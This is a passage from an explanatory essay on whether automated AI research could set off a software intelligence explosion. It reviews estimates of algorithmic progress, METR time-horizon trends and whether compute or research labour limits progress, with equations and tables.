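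The American economy shows how severe this problem can be. Erdil and colleagues examined 67 yearly values of productivity and research input from 1948 to 2014. The two series moved together so closely that the 67 values were about as useful as three for estimating the exponents separately. The data could not even rule out that research input had no effect on productivity. Earlier studies of whole economies also disagree widely. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) includes estimates of φ, the exponent on existing ideas, as low as 0.02 and as high as 1.44.

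Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Companies put more money into research that looks promising, so fast progress may attract effort as well as result from it. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changes research effort but doesn't affect progress in any other way. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor in chess and found none that they trusted.

The estimate of r also depends on whose effort is counted. Language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and much of the inspiration for these came from computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that work, just as a count of OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out what OpenAI learned from universities. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic inputs have grown more slowly than those of the companies. If so, including them would lower the measured growth of effort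 and raise r. But many academic ideas may not work at the scale of frontier models, in which case leaving them out has little effect on the estimate.

Better measurements would still come from outside the range that matters for a takeoff. Jones's equation was meant for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas a takeoff could multiply research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation sets no hard limit on parallel work, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress almost at once. Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of A limits how much extra effort can achieve, but its parameters are even harder to estimate. Jones's equation also treats having smarter AI researchers as equivalent to having more of them. Ho and Whitfill object that endless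 copies of GPT-2 would change little, and that nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one much smarter researcher is worth.

### Experiments that could measure the parameters

Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments would now be more informative than further statistical analysis of old data. They suggest giving researchers compute budgets at random and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. With random assignment, promising ideas would no longer tend to get larger budgets. Cunningham and colleagues would also randomise labour, to work out how compute and labour combine.

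Suppose doubling compute makes progress 26 percent faster, doubling labour makes it 12 percent faster, and doubling both makes it 41 percent faster. The 41 percent figure implies a λ of 0.5, and the other two imply a compute elasticity of two thirds. If compute and labour were strong complements, doubling either one alone would barely speed up progress, while doubling both would still make it 41 percent faster. Measuring φ would take longer because researchers would have to repeat the trial after algorithms had improved.

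Ho and Whitfill also propose studying two factors that the equation leaves out. They would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and measure how much progress comes from better data. If most progress comes from better data, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, though they add that AI systems might also learn to produce and filter data.

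Randomising the budgets of whole research teams is expensive. The cheapest substitute that Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers would be guessing, but they make such choices for a living. A better substitute is to use AI agents in place of human researchers. This would cost less and allow tests far outside the range of past data, because a company could give one team a hundred times as many agents as another while giving both the same compute for experiments.

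## What past training runs show

Until companies run such trials, most of the evidence must come from models they have already trained. Analysts know when a released model came out and how it scored on various tests, and they often know or can estimate how much compute was used to train it. With enough models, they can work out roughly how fast algorithmic efficiency, A, has grown, but it is much harder to establish what made it grow.

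### Treating the unexplained gain as algorithms

Suppose a model from 2022 took 100 units of training compute, and a model from 2024 gets the same test score with 10. Algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold in two years, or a little over threefold a year. Analysts rarely find two models with exactly the same score, so they first estimate how much capability normally rises with compute. They then subtract the gain expected from the extra compute and attribute the rest to better algorithms. This residual includes anything that made newer models better for their compute, even if it isn't an algorithm.

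Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the method to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of capability was loss, the error a model makes when it predicts the next piece of a text. Their equation is roughly:

loss = a/(N·e^(nt))^α + b/(D·e^(dt))^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), D is the amount of training text, and t is time in years. The constants a, b, α and β describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. The rates n and d capture the improvement over time that growth in N and D doesn't explain. If n is 0.5, for example, a model performs as well as one 65 percent larger did a year earlier. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so A grows at the rate n + d.

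Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. So A grew about 2.7-fold a year, which most people round to 3. At that pace, better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were worth as much as 22,000 times more compute. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it contributed more than better algorithms did.

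The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation, and no models in the data directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues also admit that developers introduced new algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, so the equation may misattribute an effect of one to the other.

### Why later estimates are higher

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used time horizon instead of loss as a measure closer to useful work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and records how long human experts need for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the agent should succeed half the time.

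Time horizons doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, a growth rate of 1.19 a year in natural-log units. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that, with the same algorithms, 1 percent more training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.454 percent. This implies that effective compute grew at 1.19 ÷ 0.454, or about 2.62 a year. Growth in physical training compute accounts for about 1.35 of that. The remaining 1.27 or so is growth in algorithmic efficiency, A, which rose about 3.5-fold a year.

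In February 2026, Anson Ho estimated for Epoch AI that progress across all stages of training was about 10 times a year, well above his own earlier figure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate, while Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives only 1.6 times.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth of A per year | Range |
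|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | All training, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | – |

The range for pretraining comes from a later recalculation with updated data. Ho's range for all training is an 80 percent interval, and the other two are 95 percent intervals.

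Part of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. Ho and colleagues' data stop in 2023 and leave out post-training, the training stages after a model has learned to predict text. Early reasoning models, which developers trained to work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. An estimate that covers post-training can include that gain.

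Better data raises the estimates too, and Ho suspects that it accounts for most of the progress. Distillation, in which developers train one model on the output of a stronger one, has an especially large effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Analysts normally count only the smaller model's compute and leave out what was used to train the larger one, so A seems to jump.

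The choice of models also matters. MIRI draws its line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. This measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to catch up falls, which may be much faster than a typical developer's progress. The method can also give very wrong results when there are few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million times.

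Statistical models avoid such absurdities but depend on their own assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that all companies had equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the estimate. Some of the measured gain also depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gain to two changes that mattered more as training runs grew.

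Threefold a year is a reasonable figure for algorithmic progress in pretraining up to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* provides independent support, listing three estimates between about 3 and 4, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Tenfold a year is plausible for the whole pipeline since then, but it is little more than an informed guess. Using 10 instead of 3 roughly doubles the return to research, r, in the calculation from OpenAI's growth.

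### Compute and labour grew together

Even a perfect measurement of A would not show why it grew. Companies bought more research compute, E, and trained larger models, T, while they hired more researchers, L. All of these rose fairly steadily along with A, so the data fit the idea that experiments drive discovery as well as they fit the idea that researchers do. Statisticians call this inability to separate possible causes an identification problem.

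Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI are 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for A. The value of r that fits these rates depends heavily on how the history is explained. The table shows two extreme explanations, each with the value of r that makes it fit exactly.

| | Only compute drives discovery | Only labour drives discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research, r | 1.1 ÷ 1.3 = 0.85 | 1.1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.29 |
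| Growth of A if compute growth halves | 0.55 a year | 1.1 a year |
| If compute stays fixed and AI labour doubles with A | Progress slows | Progress accelerates |

So the same history is compatible with either a software intelligence explosion or no explosion. To tell which is more likely, analysts need data from a period when one input changed without the others, or records from inside the companies. More years of steady growth would not help. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast A has grown internally, how they divide R&D spending between people, data, experiments and inference, and what share of technical advances came from AI.

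This may now be such a period, because AI agents are increasing labour faster than compute is growing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour has already about doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic without causing a compute shortage, which counts against the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument. He adds that a bottleneck could still appear later. The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed most of what METR found most informative.

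### A forecast in which only compute matters

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker worked out what one of the extreme explanations implies for the future. They assumed that research compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, which they acknowledge rules out a software intelligence explosion. They chose this assumption because they consider it plausible and because it makes the link between compute and capability simple.

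The model has two equations. The time horizon, Y, depends in some way on effective compute, A·T. Algorithmic efficiency follows the usual research equation without labour:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·E^λ

The derivation starts with the time horizon. Let γ be the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. Effective compute grows at the combined rate of its two parts, so

g_Y = γ·(g_T + g_A)

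In the long run the research equation makes A grow at r times the growth rate of research compute, so g_A = r·g_E. Compute has been growing so fast that A should settle at this rate within months. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that a company splits its R&D compute between experiments and training in constant proportions. Both parts then grow at the same rate as the total, g_C, and

g_Y = γ·(1 + r)·g_C

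The time horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at steady rates in the past. With r constant, γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, the time horizon's growth rate will remain proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate will halve the horizon's. With a γ of 0.454 and an r of 0.95, each percent of growth in compute adds about 0.89 percent to the horizon. The forecast doesn't depend on either number, because it uses only the past ratio between the two growth rates.

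Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to check whether γ is constant. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same algorithms but varied the compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each combination of model family and test, and 95 percent after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had balanced model size and data. But most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. The check also covers only the direct effect of training compute, so it provides no evidence that research compute drives discovery.

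Compute growth could slow because each further scale-up takes longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent $30 million of chips almost at once. An investment of $10 billion to $30 billion may require a very large data centre or power plant, which takes two to three years to build. A $300 billion investment may require a new chip factory, which takes four to five years.

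Whitfill and colleagues based their projection on OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, as reported by journalists. In these forecasts, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. The projection is that AI agents would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

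The flattening of the line might suggest that γ falls as training runs grow. If it does, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

### What changes if labour matters too

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers contribute. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If hiring continues at that pace while compute growth halves, the growth of the time horizon falls by about 45 percent instead of 50. The fall is again 50 percent if hiring slows along with compute, which they think is plausible because the same investment pays for both.

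Labour makes so little difference partly because training compute also raises capability directly. Suppose compute contributes nothing to discovery, so A keeps growing at 1.27 a year even if compute growth slows. Training compute had been adding about another 1.35. If growth in training compute halves, effective compute grows at about 1.9 a year instead of 2.6, and growth in the time horizon still falls by about a quarter. The loss is therefore between a quarter and a half, depending on how much discovery comes from research compute.

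This range would not hold if labour began to grow much faster. With two thirds of research effort coming from compute and an r of 0.95, labour would have to grow about 50-fold a year to make up for the halving. No company can hire people at that rate, but the rapid spread of AI agents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 suggests that the number of agents could grow that fast, at least for a while. The forecast may therefore be badly wrong for the takeoff that most of this debate concerns, even if it is reasonable when the researchers are human.

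### The forecast against later measurements

The slowdown was predicted to start in about 2028, and Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute spending show no sign of it yet. So far, only the assumption that the ratio between compute growth and capability growth is constant can be tested.

That ratio has not held up well. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and still found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019. For models released since 2024, though, *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons doubled about every 3.5 months. Horizons were growing about 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, without a matching rise in compute growth. After two years at this pace, horizons would be about ten times longer than under the old trend.

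Results from individual models support the same conclusion. Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the old trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours early that year.

If γ were still 0.454, a tenfold yearly rise in the time horizon would require A to grow about 40-fold a year. That is within MIRI's range but four times Ho's best guess. It seems more likely that the link between effective compute and time horizon has changed. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which companies could expand very quickly while it took up only a small part of training compute. If that is right, progress should slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, and the old ratio might return. But a new method would still have raised capabilities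 well beyond the level expected from the growth in compute.

Measurement error could account for some of the apparent break. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. Systematic errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The growth rate, on which the forecast depends, is therefore more robust than the horizon estimates. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

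Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

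### Developers with little compute

If research compute drives discovery, developers with few chips, such as those in China, should discover less and fall behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet the best Chinese models had not fallen far behind the best American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

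A small gap in capability doesn't show that the Chinese companies are as good at finding new algorithms, because they can also copy other companies' methods or train on other companies' models. Epoch AI considers these possibilities separately.

The evidence is mixed on how much companies with less compute discover on their own. A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to save compute, and DeepSeek has produced well-known innovations, including a form of attention (the part of a model that relates words to each other) that uses less compute. But many of the largest advances, such as modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI concludes that companies with more compute probably discover more.

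This is roughly what we would expect if experiments drive discovery, but the companies with the most chips also pay for the most sought-after researchers. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. So when we compare companies, it is again hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of talent.

Copying a method can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its reasoning model, R1, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Even so, a follower who learned every detail on release day would need perhaps three months for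 a new training run, and the leader would make further progress during that time. Leaders can also copy from followers, especially those that publish their models.

Distillation helps followers more than the leader, who has already paid to train the stronger model. Developers used R1's output to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The largest of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94.3 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3 percent for R1. On a graduate-level science test, it scored 62.1 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 33.8 percent on the science test. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but can't close it across a broad range of skills.

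Followers' results are poor evidence of how productive their own research compute is, because a company that distils a frontier model also benefits from the leader's experiments. The Chinese companies' ability to keep up does not show that research can succeed without large amounts of compute, since other companies may have used much of the compute that their results depended on.

Recent American measures have begun to restrict both distillation and access to chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One unnamed source attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4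 match models three or four times its size. If true, this would be a gain from Z.ai's own research.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to these overseas chips entirely.

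This is an expectation from a company with an interest in the rules, and it concerns release dates rather than algorithms. Fewer chips would slow final training runs as well as experiments. The implied elasticity of Moonshot's pace with respect to compute also depends on how much compute it lost. If its pace halved after it lost half its compute, the elasticity would be 1, but the same slowdown after a 90 percent loss would imply an elasticity of only 0.3.

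The slowdown also might not last. In the research equation, a sudden loss of compute slows progress at first, but the long-run growth rate of A depends on how fast research compute grows, not on its level. If Moonshot found other chips and its compute grew at the old rate again, its algorithms would eventually return to their old rate of improvement, but from a lower starting point.

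## How far research labour can replace compute

Moonshot would have to manage with less compute and the same researchers. In a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, AI systems would instead multiply research labour, perhaps a thousandfold. How much the extra labour could achieve depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The Cobb-Douglas form sets σ at exactly 1. If σ is even slightly below 1, research effort has an upper limit however much labour is added, and much of the argument about compute bottlenecks is about how high that limit is.

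### The ceiling in the formula

Economists have a more general formula in which σ can take any constant value:

F = (γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

F is research effort, E is research compute, L is research labour and ρ is 1 − 1/σ. The weight γ sets how much compute matters at the start and is unrelated to the γ in the time-horizon forecast. As ρ goes to 0, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas form, with γ in place of ε.

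Suppose E, L and F all start at 1 and only labour grows. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as L grows (at a ρ of −1, it is 1/L). The labour term approaches zero as labour grows without limit, so F can never exceed γ^(1/ρ). The table shows the factor by which research effort rises with compute fixed and γ at 0.5.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
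| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

With ten times the labour, a ρ of −0.4 and a ρ of 0 give fairly similar results. The results differ widely only after labour has outgrown compute by much more than that. It would therefore be hard to use data from ordinary times to distinguish a ceiling of 6 (ρ = −0.4) from no ceiling (ρ = 0).

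The ceiling also depends heavily on γ. If γ is two thirds, Ho and Whitfill's central figure for compute's share of OpenAI's research spending, the ceiling drops from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4 and from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2.

These are ceilings on effort, F, and the speed of progress is proportional only to F^λ. With λ at 0.5, a 32-fold rise in effort makes progress 5.7 times as fast, and a 5.7-fold rise makes it 2.4 times as fast. The speed-up would also fade as ideas get harder to find. With φ at 0.5, a 2.4-fold speed-up is gone once algorithmic efficiency, A, has risen 5.7-fold.

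### When progress would explode

Whitfill and Wu add AI researchers to this formula, so that labour rises with A, and ask when A would grow explosively with a fixed stock of compute.

| σ | Condition for an explosion | In terms of the return to research, r |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | (1 − γ)·r > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | no value of r is enough if φ is below 1 |

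If σ is above 1, labour can eventually drive research almost alone, and whether progress explodes no longer depends on the fixed amount of compute. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off at its ceiling, and progress can explode only if φ is above 1, which is implausible.

The sharp line at σ = 1 matters less for a real takeoff than the table suggests, because values below 1 can have very different effects. If γ is 0.5, a σ of 0.95 implies a ceiling of about 500,000 on research effort, and algorithms might reach physical limits long before research effort reached that ceiling. A σ of 0.5 would stop a takeoff almost immediately.

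### What company budgets imply

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The higher σ is, the more strongly a company's ratio of compute to labour responds to their relative prices. In logarithms:

ln(E/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/p)

Here w is the average wage and p is the price of a unit of computing. Whitfill and Wu fit the equation to 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024, 11 of them from DeepMind, and give each company its own constant. They assume that AI did none of the research in this period, so L is the number of staff.

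Whitfill and Wu's inputs involved a lot of guesswork. The headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. DeepMind and OpenAI disclosed their total staff costs in some years, but for other companies and years Whitfill and Wu relied on job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for speed. For training compute, T, they added up each company's known models from Epoch AI's database. They had no data series for research compute, E, so they set it to a third of T for every company in every year, because journalists had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024.

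The resulting estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and an explosion would require only that r be above 1.

But this version treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the models that a company is trying to improve. A budget that covered many full-sized tests of a 2016 model would not cover one test of a 2024 model. Whitfill and Wu therefore try an alternative in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, x·E/T. The factor x allows for smaller tests. If experiments a thousandth of the size of the final run are just as informative, x is 1,000. The equation gains a term:

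ln(E/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/p) + (1 − σ)·ln T

As long as x doesn't change over time, it becomes part of the constant term, and its value isn't needed to estimate σ. The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, so the result suggests that σ is close to zero. If σ were zero, companies would need researchers and near-frontier experiments in fixed proportions, and extra AI researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more of these experiments.

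### Why the same data give opposite answers

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Over some years, computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, the compute used for training grows 1,000-fold and a company's staff doubles. Research compute stays at a third of training compute, so it also grows 1,000-fold.

The company now has 500 times as much raw compute per employee, after a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to labour. Such a strong response to prices implies that compute is easy to substitute for labour, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.7 by this measure.

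If compute is measured in near-frontier experiments, its price has risen instead of fallen. Each experiment takes 1,000 times as much compute, at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The company runs the same number of experiments as before with twice the staff, so experiments per employee have only halved. That is a small reduction for a 100-fold price increase, and it gives a σ of 0.15.

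If σ were exactly 1, the choice of unit would make no difference, because compute would keep the same share of spending either way. The further σ is from 1, the more the result depends on what researchers need, which is a question about machine learning that can't be answered from budgets.

Whitfill and Wu offer one statistical argument in favour of near-frontier experiments. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should have left σ about where it was, and it fell from 2.58 to roughly zero. The argument isn't conclusive, because both versions could be wrong. They also reran the regressions in several ways:

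| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different price of compute | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. Whitfill and Wu describe all of these results as qualitatively similar, which seems to overstate the similarity in the raw-compute column. Even that column, which favours an explosion, doesn't do so reliably. Its estimate from 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1, and treating better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute, as the last row does, is enough to bring σ below 1. A σ of 0.89 would still put the ceiling in the hundreds if γ is 0.5, or at about 30 if γ is two thirds.

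### The assumed ratio of research to training compute

The near-frontier estimates look much steadier, but this is partly an artefact of E always being a third of T, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every company-year. The regression can therefore only compare a constant with changes in staff, wages and chip prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of E to T has moved a lot.

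The level of the ratio is certainly wrong. By Epoch AI's accounting, OpenAI's development compute outside final runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs in 2024, rather than a third as much. Most of what OpenAI recorded as "training" spending must therefore have gone to work other than final runs. Since the database that supplies T covers mostly final runs, Whitfill and Wu's figure for OpenAI's research compute in 2024 is too low by a factor of up to 27.

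An error of the same size every year would not bias the estimates, because the constant would absorb it, but a ratio of research to training compute that changed with prices would bias both. In the example above, research compute would have to fall 50-fold relative to training compute for the near-frontier σ to reach 1. For the Allen Institute's language models, development compute instead rose relative to the final training run, which would make σ even lower. Estimates for the large companies start only in 2024, so nobody outside them knows how the ratio changed in the decade before.

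Later work has not settled how far research labour can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues list research compute as a bottleneck only if it and model capabilities are strong complements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves research compute out of its model but notes that compute could be a strong complement to labour.

### The argument from manufacturing

Before there were estimates for AI companies, sceptics used one from another industry. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. The essay argues that if AI research is similar, a software intelligence explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

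The essay doesn't show how it gets from 0.7 to "less than an order of magnitude", but the research equation gives a similar result. With compute fixed, progress accelerates only while r times the elasticity of effort with respect to labour is above 1. With equal weights, that elasticity starts at one half and falls as labour grows, so progress never accelerates if r is 2 or less. If r is 3, which is higher than most estimates, acceleration ends when A has risen 5.7-fold. With the same r and a ρ of −0.2, it would end at 32-fold.

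Epoch AI adds evidence from research itself. Among the kinds of software its researchers have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though it can't show how well labour would replace them. Epoch AI also notes that programmers have already automated much of their work with software libraries and coding tools, yet science has not sped up dramatically. It grants that all this evidence is poor and that σ in AI research could be 1 or higher, but considers an explosion unlikely by default.

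The point about past automation is now dated. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The estimated speedup is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

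Research compute may explain part of Anthropic's acceleration, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of progress is proportional to L^0.55·E^0.45, where L is labour and E is research compute. Under this formula, doubling the speed of progress takes 3.5 times the labour if research compute is fixed, but only twice the labour if research compute also doubles. After counting the extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

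Neither figure is a strong test of the ceiling, because both imply speedups that would fit under a ceiling as low as 2. If AI labour supplied 80 percent of a doubling, measured in logarithms, it made research about 1.7 times as fast. If it supplied half, it made research 1.4 times as fast.

### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson's note for Forethought reverses the manufacturing argument by inferring ρ from how large a maximum speed-up seems plausible. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. With γ at 0.5 and λ at 1, these imply that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers, working with today's chips, could speed up algorithmic progress by at most 2 to 100 times, depending on ρ. Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible and a maximum below 30 somewhat implausible, so he concludes that ρ in AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

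This reasoning depends on a judgement about what abundant labour could do, which is roughly the point in dispute. Davidson says that conversations with AI researchers informed his judgement, and that a sceptic could answer that the maximum speed is low. The result also depends on his choice of λ. If λ is 0.5, a 30-fold maximum speed requires a ρ of about −0.1, so anyone who shares his intuition about speed but expects much duplicated work should put ρ even closer to 0.

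He argues for a high maximum first because abundant researchers could use compute more efficiently than companies do now. They could design sharper tests, stop them early, run experiments at smaller scale and tune every piece of software involved. He notes that a washing-machine factory has no equivalent to running a smaller experiment. Some improvements also need little experimental compute, such as better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The formula for F assumes that research needs both labour and compute, but a company with a glut of AI labour could choose whichever route to better AI makes the most use of that labour.

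Davidson also thinks bottlenecks weaken with time. Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be higher, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. In an extreme thought experiment, which Davidson credits to Greenblatt, an endless supply of AI researchers could replace experimental compute by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This shows that a strict ceiling can't hold as research labour grows without limit.

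Estimates of how well labour can replace capital in other industries come from a narrow range, in which the ratio of labour to capital might vary by a factor of two, so they may not hold far outside it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same worry about the research equation. This uncertainty weakens the sceptics' argument that compute limits how much extra research labour can speed up progress, but it weakens forecasts of an explosion just as much.

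Davidson's point that AI systems would become smarter and faster, as well as more numerous, is harder to dismiss, because manufacturing data only show what happens when a factory hires more workers. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be 6 times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill suggest checking this by seeing whether advances come mostly from the companies with the most compute or from the same few people again and again.

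### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Davidson's most consequential argument against the sceptics is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability, so a fixed stock of chips does not fix the number of experiments. If algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplies both the experiments and the AI researchers that the same chips can support, research effort rises in proportion to A, whatever the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and compute. Fixed compute then no longer caps research effort, and the condition for an explosion is again that the returns to research effort, r, are above 1.

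Training efficiency and inference efficiency may not improve together. Most experiments consist of training, while AI researchers run on inference, and a method that reduces the compute needed for one may do little for the other. If σ is below 1, whichever improves more slowly limits the pace of progress.

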